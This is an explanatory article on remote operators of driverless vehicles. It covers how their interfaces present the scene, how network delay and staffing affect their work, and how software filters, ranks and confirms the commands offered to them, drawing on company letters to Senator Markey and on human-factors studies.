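# Remote operators of self-driving vehicles: how interfaces warn against, withhold and confirm risky actions

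## Remote operators and how a request for help runs

A remote operator is a person outside a self-driving vehicle who helps it, or drives it, over a data link. Companies that run robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) and driverless trucks employ remote operators in operations centres, sometimes in another state or on another continent. They intervene when the automated driving system, the onboard software and hardware that drive the vehicle, meets a situation it cannot resolve alone.

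Driverless vehicles still need people because no automated driving system can handle every road and every event on it. Engineers design each system for a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain, such as particular streets, up to a certain speed and in certain weather. When a car reaches the edge of that domain, a person at the wheel can take over, but a driverless car has no driver to do so. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats remote operation as a bridging technology, a way to get the vehicle past a limit in the middle of a trip. The limits are often mundane, such as the fallen trees, flooded streets and emergency crews blocking a lane mentioned in *Smart Choices* (2023), the robotaxi company Motional's account of its own service.

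Much of the public detail about how remote operators work comes from the companies themselves. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent questions to seven of them. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied by letter, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, critically reviews those replies. The letters come from interested parties, and no company would disclose how often its operators step in, but some of the detail is useful. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, and it credits the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. The situations that prompt requests therefore change as the software improves, and an interface that suits one year's requests may not suit the next year's.

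### Assistance, driving and monitoring

Researchers commonly sort remote operation by how much the operator does. *Remote monitoring* is a one-way stream of information from the vehicle to the operator. In *remote assistance*, the operator answers questions or chooses a manoeuvre, and the vehicle drives. In *remote driving*, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated cars through road works, uses this ranking. SAE J3016, an engineering standard that much of the literature builds on, also describes assistance as "event-driven", meaning that it responds to a particular difficulty and then ends.

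Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the operator's input enters the automated driving system, not by the equipment the operator uses. The system senses its surroundings, plans a behaviour, a path and a speed, and then controls the steering, throttle and brakes. The operator is assisting if the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. An operator can therefore assist even with a steering wheel and pedals. In their example, a car has stopped because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The operator "drives" over the shadow, but the onboard software uses this input only to establish that the shadow is harmless, then drives on by itself.

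Drawing a path on a screen is close to the border between remote assistance and remote driving. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes waypoint guidance, in which the operator clicks points on a camera image or a map, software joins them into a path, and the vehicle follows that path while reacting to what its own sensors detect. The vehicle's route can differ somewhat from the clicked points. Under Shi and colleagues' criterion, this is assistance. Trajectory guidance, in which the operator takes over more of the perception and planning, is harder to classify because *Introducing ROADS* counts it as assistance but acknowledges an earlier classification that counts it as driving. Operators can also override the system without steering, by giving single commands such as ordering a safe stop or sounding the horn. Shi and colleagues note that some researchers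 call these commands remote intervention.

The same authors do not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because a person can only watch effectively when it is clear what to watch for. Companies organise it differently. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told Markey that its operators do not watch vehicles continuously and only respond to requests. Zoox wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but get involved only when a vehicle sends a request. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests, and internal software assigns the vehicle each operator connects to.

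All seven companies describe what their remote operators ordinarily do as assistance. Only Tesla reported that its operators may take direct control on the road, as a last resort and at very low speed. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road, but had never used it outside training.

### A fallen branch, step by step

A robotaxi with one passenger is driving on a two-lane street after a storm. A branch blocks its whole lane. The only way past is across the solid line into the oncoming lane, and a nearby bend hides any approaching traffic. Most human drivers would stop, look, perhaps creep forward, and go around, but the car's rules forbid it to cross the line.

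Motional described a very similar case, in which a car stops because the only available path would break a traffic rule, "like crossing over a lane divider". The car's operational design domain might cover the street, speed and weather, but not travel on the wrong side of a solid line.

The car's software starts the request, for example when the perception software detects an object that fills the lane and the planning software finds no permissible path around it. But Obinna Asinugo, then a product manager at Motional, said that the stopped car has usually generated several solutions already and needs a person to confirm which one to take. According to Waymo's letter, its cars may also send a request when they could confidently proceed, as an additional safeguard.

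Next the car slows or stops. Motional's cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly when they request help. If no solution arrives, the car should end up in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when it cannot safely go on. The car behind the branch might stand at the kerb with its hazard lights flashing. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since the car still takes up road space and other drivers have to get past it and the branch.

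The car then sends its question together with sensor data. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes operators who see live feeds from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has perceived, and who can rewind the feeds to see how the scene came about. Motional's cars send the context and a proposed plan. Here the operator would see the intended path drawn in and decide whether the car may pass to the left of the branch.

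Waymo's software assigns each request to an available operator whom the company has trained and certified for that type of request. Each operator's account gives access only to the tools that the certification covers. Zoox tracks how busy its operators are across its centres. When the load grows, it will activate more staff, move sessions to another centre or take robotaxis out of service.

The operator now has to understand the street within a few seconds. Human-factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. In the branch example, the operator has to notice the solid line and a van in the distance, realise that the bend could hide a second vehicle behind the van, and foresee that the van will reach the branch before the car has cleared it. The share of the operator's mental capacity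 that this takes up is called workload. It is low when the branch lies on a clear, straight street in good light, and much higher when there is grainy video, a nervous passenger on the audio link and a bend.

The operator can answer in several ways. Waymo's operators can indicate that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for it to evaluate. Motional's operators can draw a path in seconds. In both systems, the operator can make two kinds of error. If she sees the van and decides that the car should wait, but clicks "proceed" because the two buttons are side by side, she has made a slip, an error in carrying out the right intention. If she overlooks the bend, believes the oncoming lane is empty and sends the instruction she meant to send, she has made a mistake, an error in the intention itself. A prompt asking her to confirm might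 catch the slip, but she would probably confirm the mistake because she would still believe the lane was empty.

When the automated driving system receives the answer, it checks it against current sensor data. All the companies say their vehicles reject unsafe advice. Waymo points to a video in which one of its cars delays a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it; the car behind the branch would likewise wait until the van had passed. How much this check can do depends on what the operator tells the car. "Go round on the left" leaves obstacle detection intact, but "It is only twigs, drive over it" tells the system to disregard an object it has detected. Shi and colleagues warn that this second kind of answer can compromise collision avoidance and take the vehicle outside its operational design domain, and they regard continued monitoring by the operator as mandatory when it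 is given.

Companies' published accounts also differ on whether a car could accept the crossing at all. May Mobility wrote that its operators suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, which describes the branch case. Waymo illustrates its tool with a car that makes room for a truck by using a private driveway, something its cars traditionally do not do. Motional lists the lane divider as a reason for asking for help, but says its robotaxi refuses any suggestion that breaks driving rules. If that holds without exception, an operator's approval would not get a Motional car past the branch, and someone would have to clear the road or fetch the car.

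If all goes well, the car crosses the line, returns to its lane and carries on, and the operator goes back to the pool. Aurora records the session from the moment an operator opens the assistance tool. May Mobility writes every proposal into the vehicle's log and records operators' screens during their shifts. Motional also uses human-reviewed paths as training data, so that its cars need help less often.

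When remote help does not free the car, someone has to go to it. In March 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a street in Austin, Texas, during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios, in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, reported that a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists, climbed in and drove it into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

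### Who answers, and from where

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figure from any of the seven companies: about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, as of 17 February 2026. That is about one operator for every 43 vehicles, but the fleet includes vehicles that are charging or parked, so the number of cars in traffic per operator at a given hour may be quite different. The fleet has since grown. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) relays press reports of about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, with 8,000 expected by the end of the year. Dividing those numbers by February's 70 operators would be misleading, because Waymo adjusts its staffing to the volume of requests and expects requests per mile to keep falling.

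Waymo's operators work at two sites in the United States, one in Arizona and one in Michigan, and two in the Philippines, with about half the operators in each country. The most experienced belong to an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, which deals with collisions, police, towing and similar matters. The other six companies keep all their operators in the United States, and none gave a headcount. Aurora has operators in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh; Tesla in Austin and Palo Alto; and Motional in Las Vegas. May Mobility employs "a relatively small number" in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

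The Philippine sites have drawn the most criticism. Waymo requires operators there to hold a local driver's licence rather than an American one, and Markey's office objects that a foreign driving test is no substitute because the rules of the road differ. Waymo replies that it trains its overseas operators in local road rules, tests them for each type of request and recertifies everyone every six months. Motional's operators hold US licences, except for a few who cannot obtain one because of a physical disability. In the branch example, local law determines whether a driver may cross a solid line to get round the obstruction, and the operator should know that law. But a licence is only an indirect measure of such knowledge. Error rates by site would be far better evidence, and neither Waymo nor the senator's office published any.

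Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row. May Mobility's shifts last seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and a half-hour lunch. Tesla's operators typically do seven and a half hours of active work, and Waymo gives examples of nine-hour shifts. None of the letters includes data on how accuracy changes over a shift.

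### Delay

Markey also asked the companies about latency, the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. The table combines the figures in the letters with those his office obtained in follow-up correspondence. All figures are one-way times in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | Average or typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US sites | 150 ms (median) | no figure published |
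| Waymo, Philippine sites | 250 ms (median) | no figure published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | no figure published |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | no figure published |
| Zoox | no figure published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | no figure published | no figure published |
| Tesla | no figure published | no figure published |

Delays of this size matter for remote driving because a car at 30 km/h covers about 2.5 metres in 300 ms. The operator would always see where the car had been, and each steering correction would reach the car later still. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) collects the experiments. One group found little effect on remote drivers below 170 ms and another found little below 300 ms, while performance worsened above 300 ms in some studies and above 700 ms in others. On a closed track, an operator could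 still follow a lane at 30 km/h with a constant delay of 500 ms. Variable delay does more harm than its average suggests. One team halved driving errors by padding a variable delay that averaged 97 ms into a constant 358 ms. The average alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a link is good enough for steering, and only two of the seven companies supplied a worst case.

Network delay matters less for a car waiting behind a branch, because it is stopped and its own software handles braking and steering when it moves. Goodall reasons that a vehicle that asks for help from a safe place, ideally while stopped, can tolerate a reasonable delay. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* finds waypoint guidance more robust to network delay because the operator leaves low-level control to the vehicle. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds",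 and nearly all of that is a person looking and deciding. If the answer takes five seconds, a van approaching at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres before it arrives, and the extra 100 ms of transmission to the Philippines adds less than a metre and a half.

Markey's office takes a stricter view, arguing that every millisecond counts in a dangerous situation and that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. That threshold comes from research on steering, and the office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote *assistance* dangerous. Its worry is still sound, because the operator judges a picture that is out of date by the time the answer arrives. The operator's thinking time adds far more to this delay than the network does, so cutting 100 ms from the link would make little difference. The car protects the passenger behind the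 branch by checking the oncoming lane again just before it pulls out.

Waiting for a free operator can add much more than either. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) stated that from about 5 p.m. these requests far exceeded their usual volume, operators took longer to respond, and some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m. the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, including stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Of the 1,593 stops, over 96% ended with the car driving on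 by itself.

Waymo told Markey a few weeks later that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an operator answers. Both accounts can be true, because a car can keep looking for its own solution after asking some questions but must stay in place until a person replies to others. When many cars send the same question of this second kind at once, the wait grows from seconds to minutes. Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out so that its cars ask less often.

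## What the operator sees when a vehicle asks for help

The operator who answers the request about the fallen branch has not travelled down the street. She has to learn from her screens what the speed limit is and whether the van in the distance is moving or parked.

Much of the published research on those screens comes from the German Aerospace Center, a national institute that also studies transport. In *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024) point out that the operator sees the street only after sensors record it, a data link transmits the data and a workstation reconstructs the scene, and that each step can distort it. They cite earlier work in which people viewing a place over video had trouble orienting themselves and identifying objects.

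In one test scene, a shuttle stops at a puddle because its software classifies the reflections of buildings in the water as an obstacle. The operator must notice the puddle and the buildings, realise that the shapes in the water are reflections, and conclude that the road is clear.

### Video, live and rewound

Live video is the operator's main source in most designs. It can show things that the vehicle's software interprets badly, such as a police officer's hand signals. But objects can block the view, weather and light can spoil the image, and the resolution may be poor (Schrank, Wilbrink and Oehl, *Evaluation of a User Interface Displaying Augmented Video Streams*). Graf's dissertation on interfaces for remote operators, *Far Out* (2024), adds a limited field of view and weak depth perception. In the branch example, the operator can see no further round the bend than the car's cameras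 can, and she may misjudge how far away the van is.

The operator usually sees something like a driver's view through the windscreen. People recognise objects quickly in this view but estimate distances badly. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two alternatives. A bird's-eye view preserves distances and angles, but it loses height, and objects look unfamiliar from above. A view from above and behind the vehicle shows more of the surroundings, but people find it less natural, and a badly chosen angle can hide something important.

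In their experiment, 37 participants assisted a vehicle at a busy simulated junction, with and without fog. The viewpoint affected some measures, including decision time, and the researchers concluded that the best view depends heavily on the situation. Schrank (2026) draws the institute's experiments together in the dissertation *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface* and reports no major effects from replacing the driver's view. A car has no camera above it, so an overhead view has to come from roadside cameras or from software that reconstructs the scene, and a reconstruction can contain errors.

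Waymo's operators can rewind the video to recover some of the missing history. Half a minute of footage would show whether the van has moved. But the street keeps changing while they watch the recording, so the screen must show clearly which picture is live. A frozen feed is dangerous for the same reason, since an operator could mistake a ten-second-old picture of an empty lane for a live one.

When a vehicle has several cameras, the operator also has to decide which view to watch. Graf developed software that uses her head position and gaze to predict which camera she needs. This saves her from searching through menus, but if the prediction is wrong, she could miss a cyclist who appears only on another feed.

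### The scene as the vehicle perceives it

A three-dimensional reconstruction, like the one Waymo's operators see, can use data from radar and from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It can therefore show vehicles that a camera barely picks up in fog. It also leaves out most of the street's visual detail, which makes positions and distances easier to read.

The weakness of the reconstructed scene is that it comes from the same perception software that may have caused the request, so an operator who looks only at the reconstruction has no independent check on that software. If the software mistakes a reflection for an obstacle, the reconstruction will show an obstacle, and if it misses a cyclist, the reconstructed lane will be empty.

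The same weakness makes the reconstruction useful for diagnosis. When the camera shows a puddle and the reconstruction shows a solid object in the same place, the operator knows why the shuttle stopped. Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues studied displays for this purpose in *Visualizing Object Detection Algorithms in Highly Automated Vehicles*. After a simulated vehicle had stopped, participants saw its video with boxes around the detected objects, with a saliency map (shading over the parts of the image that most influenced the software), or with both. All three displays show the camera image and the software's output together, so the operator can compare them without turning to another screen.

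Boxes can also improve safety. In *Improving road user perception in adverse weather* (Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues, 2025), 34 participants helped an automated vehicle turn left, sometimes in fog. Boxes drawn from sensor data reduced collisions and improved situation awareness, particularly in fog. To avoid clutter, the display marked only the road users that mattered for the turn. In the 2026 experiment on viewpoints, boxes again compensated for poor visibility. This evidence is stronger than that from most interface studies because it includes simulated collisions as well as participants' opinions of the display.

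Operators may learn to look for boxes instead of road users. If every relevant car has had a box so far, they can easily overlook a motorcyclist without one. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The 2026 experiment tested hypotheses about fog, viewpoint and whether boxes were shown, but not about boxes that were wrong or missing. The benefit of accurate boxes in fog is well supported, but the harm from a missing box has yet to be measured. That harm could also be greatest in fog, because the camera image is then too poor for operators to notice the omission.

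Boxes must also stay synchronised with the video. *Systems and Methods for Providing an Improved Interface for Remote Assistance Operators* (Ghorbanian-Matloob, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a patent application by Uber, describes a method that timestamps each video frame and each batch of vehicle data. The software then draws the overlay from data recorded within a set interval of the frame. A timing error of 100 milliseconds would put the box for a car travelling at 50 km/h about 1.4 metres from the car. In the interface described, the operator can also remove parts of the overlay to see the video underneath. The patent application is not evidence that any company uses this design.

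### The map, the signs and the reason for the stop

A map shows what the cameras cannot see, such as the bend, the next junction and other possible routes. In Uber's application, the map also shows the vehicle's planned path and a set of predetermined stopping places. When the operator selects a stopping place, the screen draws a path to it from the vehicle's current position.

A map can mislead the operator when it is out of date or shows the vehicle in the wrong place. Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl (2021), in *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, consider a shuttle whose satellite receiver has failed. Software could estimate the shuttle's position from its last known speed, and they suggest drawing the estimated path as a dashed line in a different colour so that the operator can tell it from a measured one.

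Traffic signs pose a similar problem, because an operator who has just joined, unlike a driver, has not seen the signs the car already passed. A no-overtaking sign two hundred metres back may still apply. The interface can show a strip of recently passed signs, taken from the cameras or a stored map. However, the cameras may misread a sign or miss one behind a parked lorry, and the map may lack a temporary speed limit introduced the day before. An empty strip could therefore mean that no restriction applies or that the software failed to register one.

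The interface can also mark the reason for the stop. In Uber's application, the request includes a description of the problem, and the overlay highlights it on the video. Graf built software to help operators quickly recognise what had caused, or might soon cause, a request. A highlight saves time, but it also directs the operator's attention. If the branch is outlined in red, she looks at the branch, although the danger comes from the van and whatever may be behind the bend. A wrong label does more harm, since she may plan an unnecessary detour if a puddle is labelled "obstacle ahead".

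### Who is in control

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues argue that it must always be clear who is responsible for which task. An indicator might show whether the vehicle is driving itself, waiting for an answer or being steered by the operator.

Delay makes this indicator less reliable than it looks, because the status on the screen lags behind the vehicle's actual state. Waymo's cars often solve a problem while waiting for help, so an operator who still sees "waiting" may answer a question about a place the car has already left. If two operators can open the same request, the display must also show each of them that the other is working on it.

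In remote driving, a lost connection takes control away from the operator. Graf's Predictive Corridor overlays the scene with the vehicle's predicted position and the area in which it would keep moving if the network failed. The operator can then avoid steering towards a place where losing the connection would be dangerous. However, the corridor is a forecast and cannot account for a pedestrian who steps into it a moment later.

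### How much to show

An operator who has only a few seconds cannot study all these elements, and the right selection depends on the job. An operator who steers remotely needs to see the current speed at all times, while one who approves a manoeuvre for a stationary car needs to see the planned path and the reason the car stopped.

In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) studied which information to show operators in remote driving and remote assistance. They interviewed nine experts and compiled separate ratings of 57 pieces of information for each type of remote operation and each phase of a session. An item could be rated important while the operator was getting her bearings but dispensable once the vehicle was moving again.

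The researchers then designed two versions of a screen, one that kept the same elements throughout and one that changed the number of elements with the phase. In an online study, 36 laypeople clicked through mock-ups of both. They gave both versions good usability ratings, but rated the changing version higher and finished their tasks faster with it. Practice may explain the improvement, because the researchers did not randomise the order of the two versions. The participants were also not trained operators, and no real vehicle depended on their answers. The results suggest that changing the display by phase is promising, but they do not establish that it helps operators make safer decisions.

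### An alert that held operators back

Even a coloured border can change how often operators step in. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to play a remote operator who only monitors vehicles. Each participant completed four 15-minute trials, one each with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. Each vehicle appeared as a video in its own section of a 50-inch screen. Participants had to spot stuck vehicles and assign them to an imaginary colleague.

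Besides the forward view, each section had a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stopped, a text message such as "Stopped In Congestion", and a coloured border. The border was green when the vehicle was moving, amber once it had been stopped for ten seconds, and red when the vehicle could not determine whether it would be able to move on.

To test the amber border, Bogg and Birrell left it out during the last stop of one vehicle in each trial. Half of these stops were meant to prompt an intervention, and the rest were harmless. Participants intervened more often without the border, both when help was wanted (Z = −2.858, p = 0.004) and when it was not (Z = −3.166, p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more stuck vehicles without it.

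Bogg and Birrell report no effect size for the border. Dividing each Z value by the square root of the number of participants (24) gives r values of about 0.58 and 0.65, which are large by the usual conventions. These values indicate how consistently participants changed their behaviour, not how many interventions the border prevented.

The researchers attribute the result to an urge to act, because a stationary vehicle feels like an unfinished task and doing something feels more responsible than waiting. A simpler explanation is that the "alert" reassured participants, because the instructions had taught them that amber meant a stop that was probably temporary. They had also come to expect it after ten seconds, so its absence may have looked like a fault. The experiment measured what happens when a familiar signal disappears, and operators who had never had the signal might behave differently.

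The text message had the strongest influence. When the vehicle asked for help, participants intervened 92% of the time, and when it did not, they held back 94% of the time. Following the messages is sensible if they are accurate, but these rates also suggest that a wrong message would mislead many operators.

Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a stop lasted (r = 0.828). Stops for passengers getting in or out accounted for 53.7% of the unnecessary interventions. These stops averaged 45 seconds, and the forward camera did not show the passengers' progress. Some participants asked for a camera inside the vehicle or for updated messages, which would address the cause of the uncertainty more directly than a coloured border.

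Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when the vehicle is working as expected and no message when it is unsure. The first recommendation follows from their results, but the second is risky because a broken data link also produces no message. A "reason for stop unknown" message would let the operator distinguish an unsure vehicle from a broken link.

### The German Aerospace Center's workplace

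Companies have published little more than selected pictures of their operators' screens. Kettwich and colleagues describe, screen by screen, a complete workplace they designed for public transport control centres that would supervise driverless shuttles.

The operator's workstation has seven screens. The three in the top row show video, and the middle one always shows the front view. Below them, the left screen shows the condition of one shuttle. A green tick means normal operation, a yellow exclamation mark means a single fault, and a red cross means a complete breakdown. The central screen lists incoming requests and those in progress, with the name of the operator handling each. The right screen is a map on which arrows mark the shuttles. The seventh screen, a touchscreen built into the desk, shows the shuttle's immediate surroundings and lets the operator set waypoints outside the areas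 shaded red.

If a shuttle reports a possible obstacle, the operator clicks "Accept" to take on the request, then "Edit" to open a window with details and suggested steps. She checks on the left screen that the sensors work and looks at the video to see whether anything is in the way. She then ticks off a list of conditions and clicks "Give Clearance". She cannot override the shuttle's safety mechanisms.

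Twelve control-centre professionals, all men with at least four years' experience, used a clickable mock-up over a video conference to deal with an unclear obstacle, a steering fault and a suitcase stuck in a door. They rated its usability at 5.51 out of 7. Their workload scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire averaged between 3.5 and 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 21. Situation awareness was less impressive, at about 3 on a five-point scale in all three cases. The mock-up used still images instead of video, which may have lowered this score.

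Three of the professionals wanted urgent requests, such as a passenger's emergency call, to stand out by colour, and rated this as having the highest possible importance. Three wanted new requests highlighted, and two wanted a sound. Four wanted to see the number of passengers on board. Three wanted cameras they could move or zoom, while others thought seven screens were too many. Kettwich and colleagues proposed sounds only for top-priority requests, so that constant noise would not distract everyone in the room.

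The institute then built the workplace with real screens and simulated video. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues tested it with 34 people who had the engineering or technical qualifications that German law requires of remote operators. The participants cleared a shuttle to drive through the puddle, set waypoints around a parked vehicle and chose a new route at a road closure. To simulate the other demands of a busy shift, they also did a memory task in some trials, comparing each number they heard with the one before it or, in the harder version, the one two places back.

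| Scene | Time to resolve: alone / with harder memory task | Situation awareness (−5 to 13): alone / with harder memory task | Workload (1 to 21): alone / with harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 33 s / 34 s | 7.8 / 5.9 | 6.4 / 10.1 |
| Blocked lane | 51 s / 54 s | 7.7 / 6.1 | 6.7 / 10.3 |
| Road closure | 46 s / 54 s | 7.4 / 5.9 | 6.6 / 10.6 |

Participants took another six to eight seconds to accept a request, whether or not they were doing the memory task. They rated the workplace's usability 76 out of 100, between "good" and "excellent" on a common interpretation of the scale. The harder memory task lowered their situation awareness and raised their workload, although workload stayed below the middle of its scale.

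The extra task probably slowed participants more than the times suggest. Participants always worked through the scenes without it first, so they had more practice when it was added. They were slightly faster on average with the easier memory task than with none, though that difference was not statistically significant.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured speed and the participants' own impressions, not whether they understood the scene correctly. Someone who overlooks a hazard can still feel well informed. The obstacle in the puddle scene was always a reflection, so a participant who gave clearance without looking would have recorded a fast time. The institute's later left-turn experiments tested judgement more directly by counting collisions.

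Schrank's dissertation proposes working out which display features suit each type of request, so that the workplace can adapt to the situation or to the operator's condition. In fog, the display might add boxes around road users. For the puddle, a clear camera image beside the detected "obstacle" would be more useful.

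## Choosing which actions to offer, hide or grey out

Once the operator understands the scene, she has to tell the vehicle what to do. Tener and Lanir (2023), in *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, listed 38 possible commands, from "Change lane" and "Honk gently / aggressively" to "Call a tow truck" and "Perform a software update". Not all of them are useful in every situation, and a software update won't help a vehicle stuck behind a fallen branch, so designers try to shorten the list before the operator sees it.

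In published designs, software chooses which actions to offer in up to four steps. It identifies why the vehicle stopped, looks up the commands that suit that reason, removes any that are impossible or too risky, and ranks the rest.

### From the reason for the stop to a list of commands

Tener and Lanir of the University of Haifa first interviewed 14 experts in remote operation, who averaged 20.3 years in their fields, about why vehicles need remote help. They sorted the answers into eight categories. Road obstacles came up most often (40 mentions), followed by infrastructure problems such as broken traffic lights (35), technical faults (32), weather (22), dealing with people such as police officers (19), road surfaces (16), complex traffic (15) and rules (11). These counts reflect what experts mentioned in interviews, which may differ from what vehicles request help with on the road. The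 researchers then brainstormed the 38 commands with their design team.

To link reasons to commands, Tener and Lanir (2024), in *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, presented ten situations to 17 people who had operated ground vehicles remotely or helped to develop systems for doing so. Nine situations were shown as short simulated videos, and one, a flat tyre, was described in words. Participants named the commands they would use. For each situation, the researchers kept every command that at least three people had mentioned and listed the most popular first. "Bypass from Right" was the most popular command for a tree blocking the road, and "Continue" was the most popular for a street covered in tiles, where nothing was in the way.

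The researchers then designed a screen for the fallen tree. It shows the commands for that situation in order of popularity and keeps the rest under a "More Commands" tab. Seven participants returned to assess this and two other screens. Five were reluctant to use "Continue" because it might mean driving over the tree. Three said a U-turn made no sense on a one-way road with mud on both sides.

The screen showed both commands because several experts had proposed them for a fallen tree. The label "tree blocking the road" doesn't include details such as mud or one-way traffic, so the software also has to check each command against the particular street.

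### Removing and ranking

Two Uber patent documents set out designs for such checks, which may never have gone into use.

*Autonomous vehicle control system implementing teleassistance* (Kroop, Way and Sedgewick, 2018) describes a vehicle that generates the operator's options itself, using its map, live traffic data and sensors. The options might include waiting, ignoring an object, driving around it or taking another route. The vehicle estimates how risky each option is and how long it would take, then discards those above a threshold, such as five minutes. It can also limit the list to the best three. The operator picks one, and the vehicle carries it out.

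Motional describes a broadly similar process, in which a stopped car has usually already generated several solutions, but it may not use this method. In the fallen-branch example, the car might rate crossing into the oncoming lane near a bend as too risky to pass the threshold, and so not send that option to the operator. The operator would then see only "wait" and "take another route", with no sign that the car had considered a third possibility.

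Ghorbanian-Matloob, Chen and Willett (2022), in *Command toolbox for autonomous vehicles*, have software in the operations centre filter the commands instead. The centre serves vehicles from several companies, so the software checks what each vehicle can do and what its owner permits. One owner might let operators steer, while another lets them only set a new destination or call roadside assistance. The software leaves out reversing if the vehicle cannot drive backwards or is still moving forwards, in which case the operator must stop it first. It leaves out changing lanes if the road has only one lane or the change would cause a collision.

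The software then ranks the remaining actions by predicted success. It finds similar earlier requests and scores each action by how often operators chose it and how well it worked. The screen shows as many actions as fit, or all those above a set score. In one example, a sidebar lists "plan alternate route", "manually plan a path to avoid the obstacle" and "change lane", and a box beside the highlighted object displays a question about whether the object is a road sign.

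This kind of ranking can reinforce itself. An action that the software leaves out never builds up a record of success, because operators can't choose it, while an action at the top of the list will attract some clicks simply because of its position. The ranking can also come to favour risky actions. If the log records only whether the problem was resolved, squeezing past the branch half a second ahead of a van counts as a success, and the software will recommend that manoeuvre more strongly next time.

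### A prototype with two tabs

*Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) turns its commands into an interactive prototype for a tablet. The tablet would sit at a workstation that also has video screens, a steering wheel and pedals. Most of the tablet's screen shows the vehicle from behind and above, beside a menu with two tabs.

The contextual tab contains commands that match the detected reason for the stop. When the operator selects one, the menu moves to the next step. After "Reroute", for example, it shows "Find Alternative Route", "Cancel" and "Confirm". The "All Commands" tab contains every command, grouped by purpose, and has a search button. Buttons for frequent actions, such as contacting a passenger or switching to remote driving, stay at the bottom of the view whatever the reason for the stop.

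The interface therefore makes unlikely commands less prominent but does not block them. Tener and Lanir consider the full list especially useful when the software fails to identify why the vehicle needs help. They assume that a vehicle will usually identify what stopped it.

Fourteen people tested the prototype. Twelve had extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army, and two had developed such systems in close contact with operators. The prototype consisted of 175 screens made from still images of a simulation. Participants clicked through them during a video call, thinking aloud, in sessions that averaged 90 minutes. The situations were police blocking a road, a busy junction and a static obstacle, and the researchers asked participants to resolve each one with several different commands.

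Afterwards, participants filled in a standard usability questionnaire, scored from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). The researchers left out two questions that did not suit a click-through prototype and compared the results with benchmarks from 21 other studies.

| Usability measure | Prototype | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| Usefulness of the system | 2.36 | 2.80 |
| Quality of information | 3.46 | 3.02 |
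| Quality of the interface | 2.71 | 2.49 |

Tener and Lanir describe these scores as good overall. The scores are close to average, better than the benchmark for usefulness and worse for information and interface quality. With 14 participants, any of these differences could be due to chance. On an acceptance questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, the prototype got 0.89 for usefulness and 1.05 for satisfaction. All but one participant thought guiding a vehicle by commands was realistic and desirable. One of them estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten and the rest would need remote driving.

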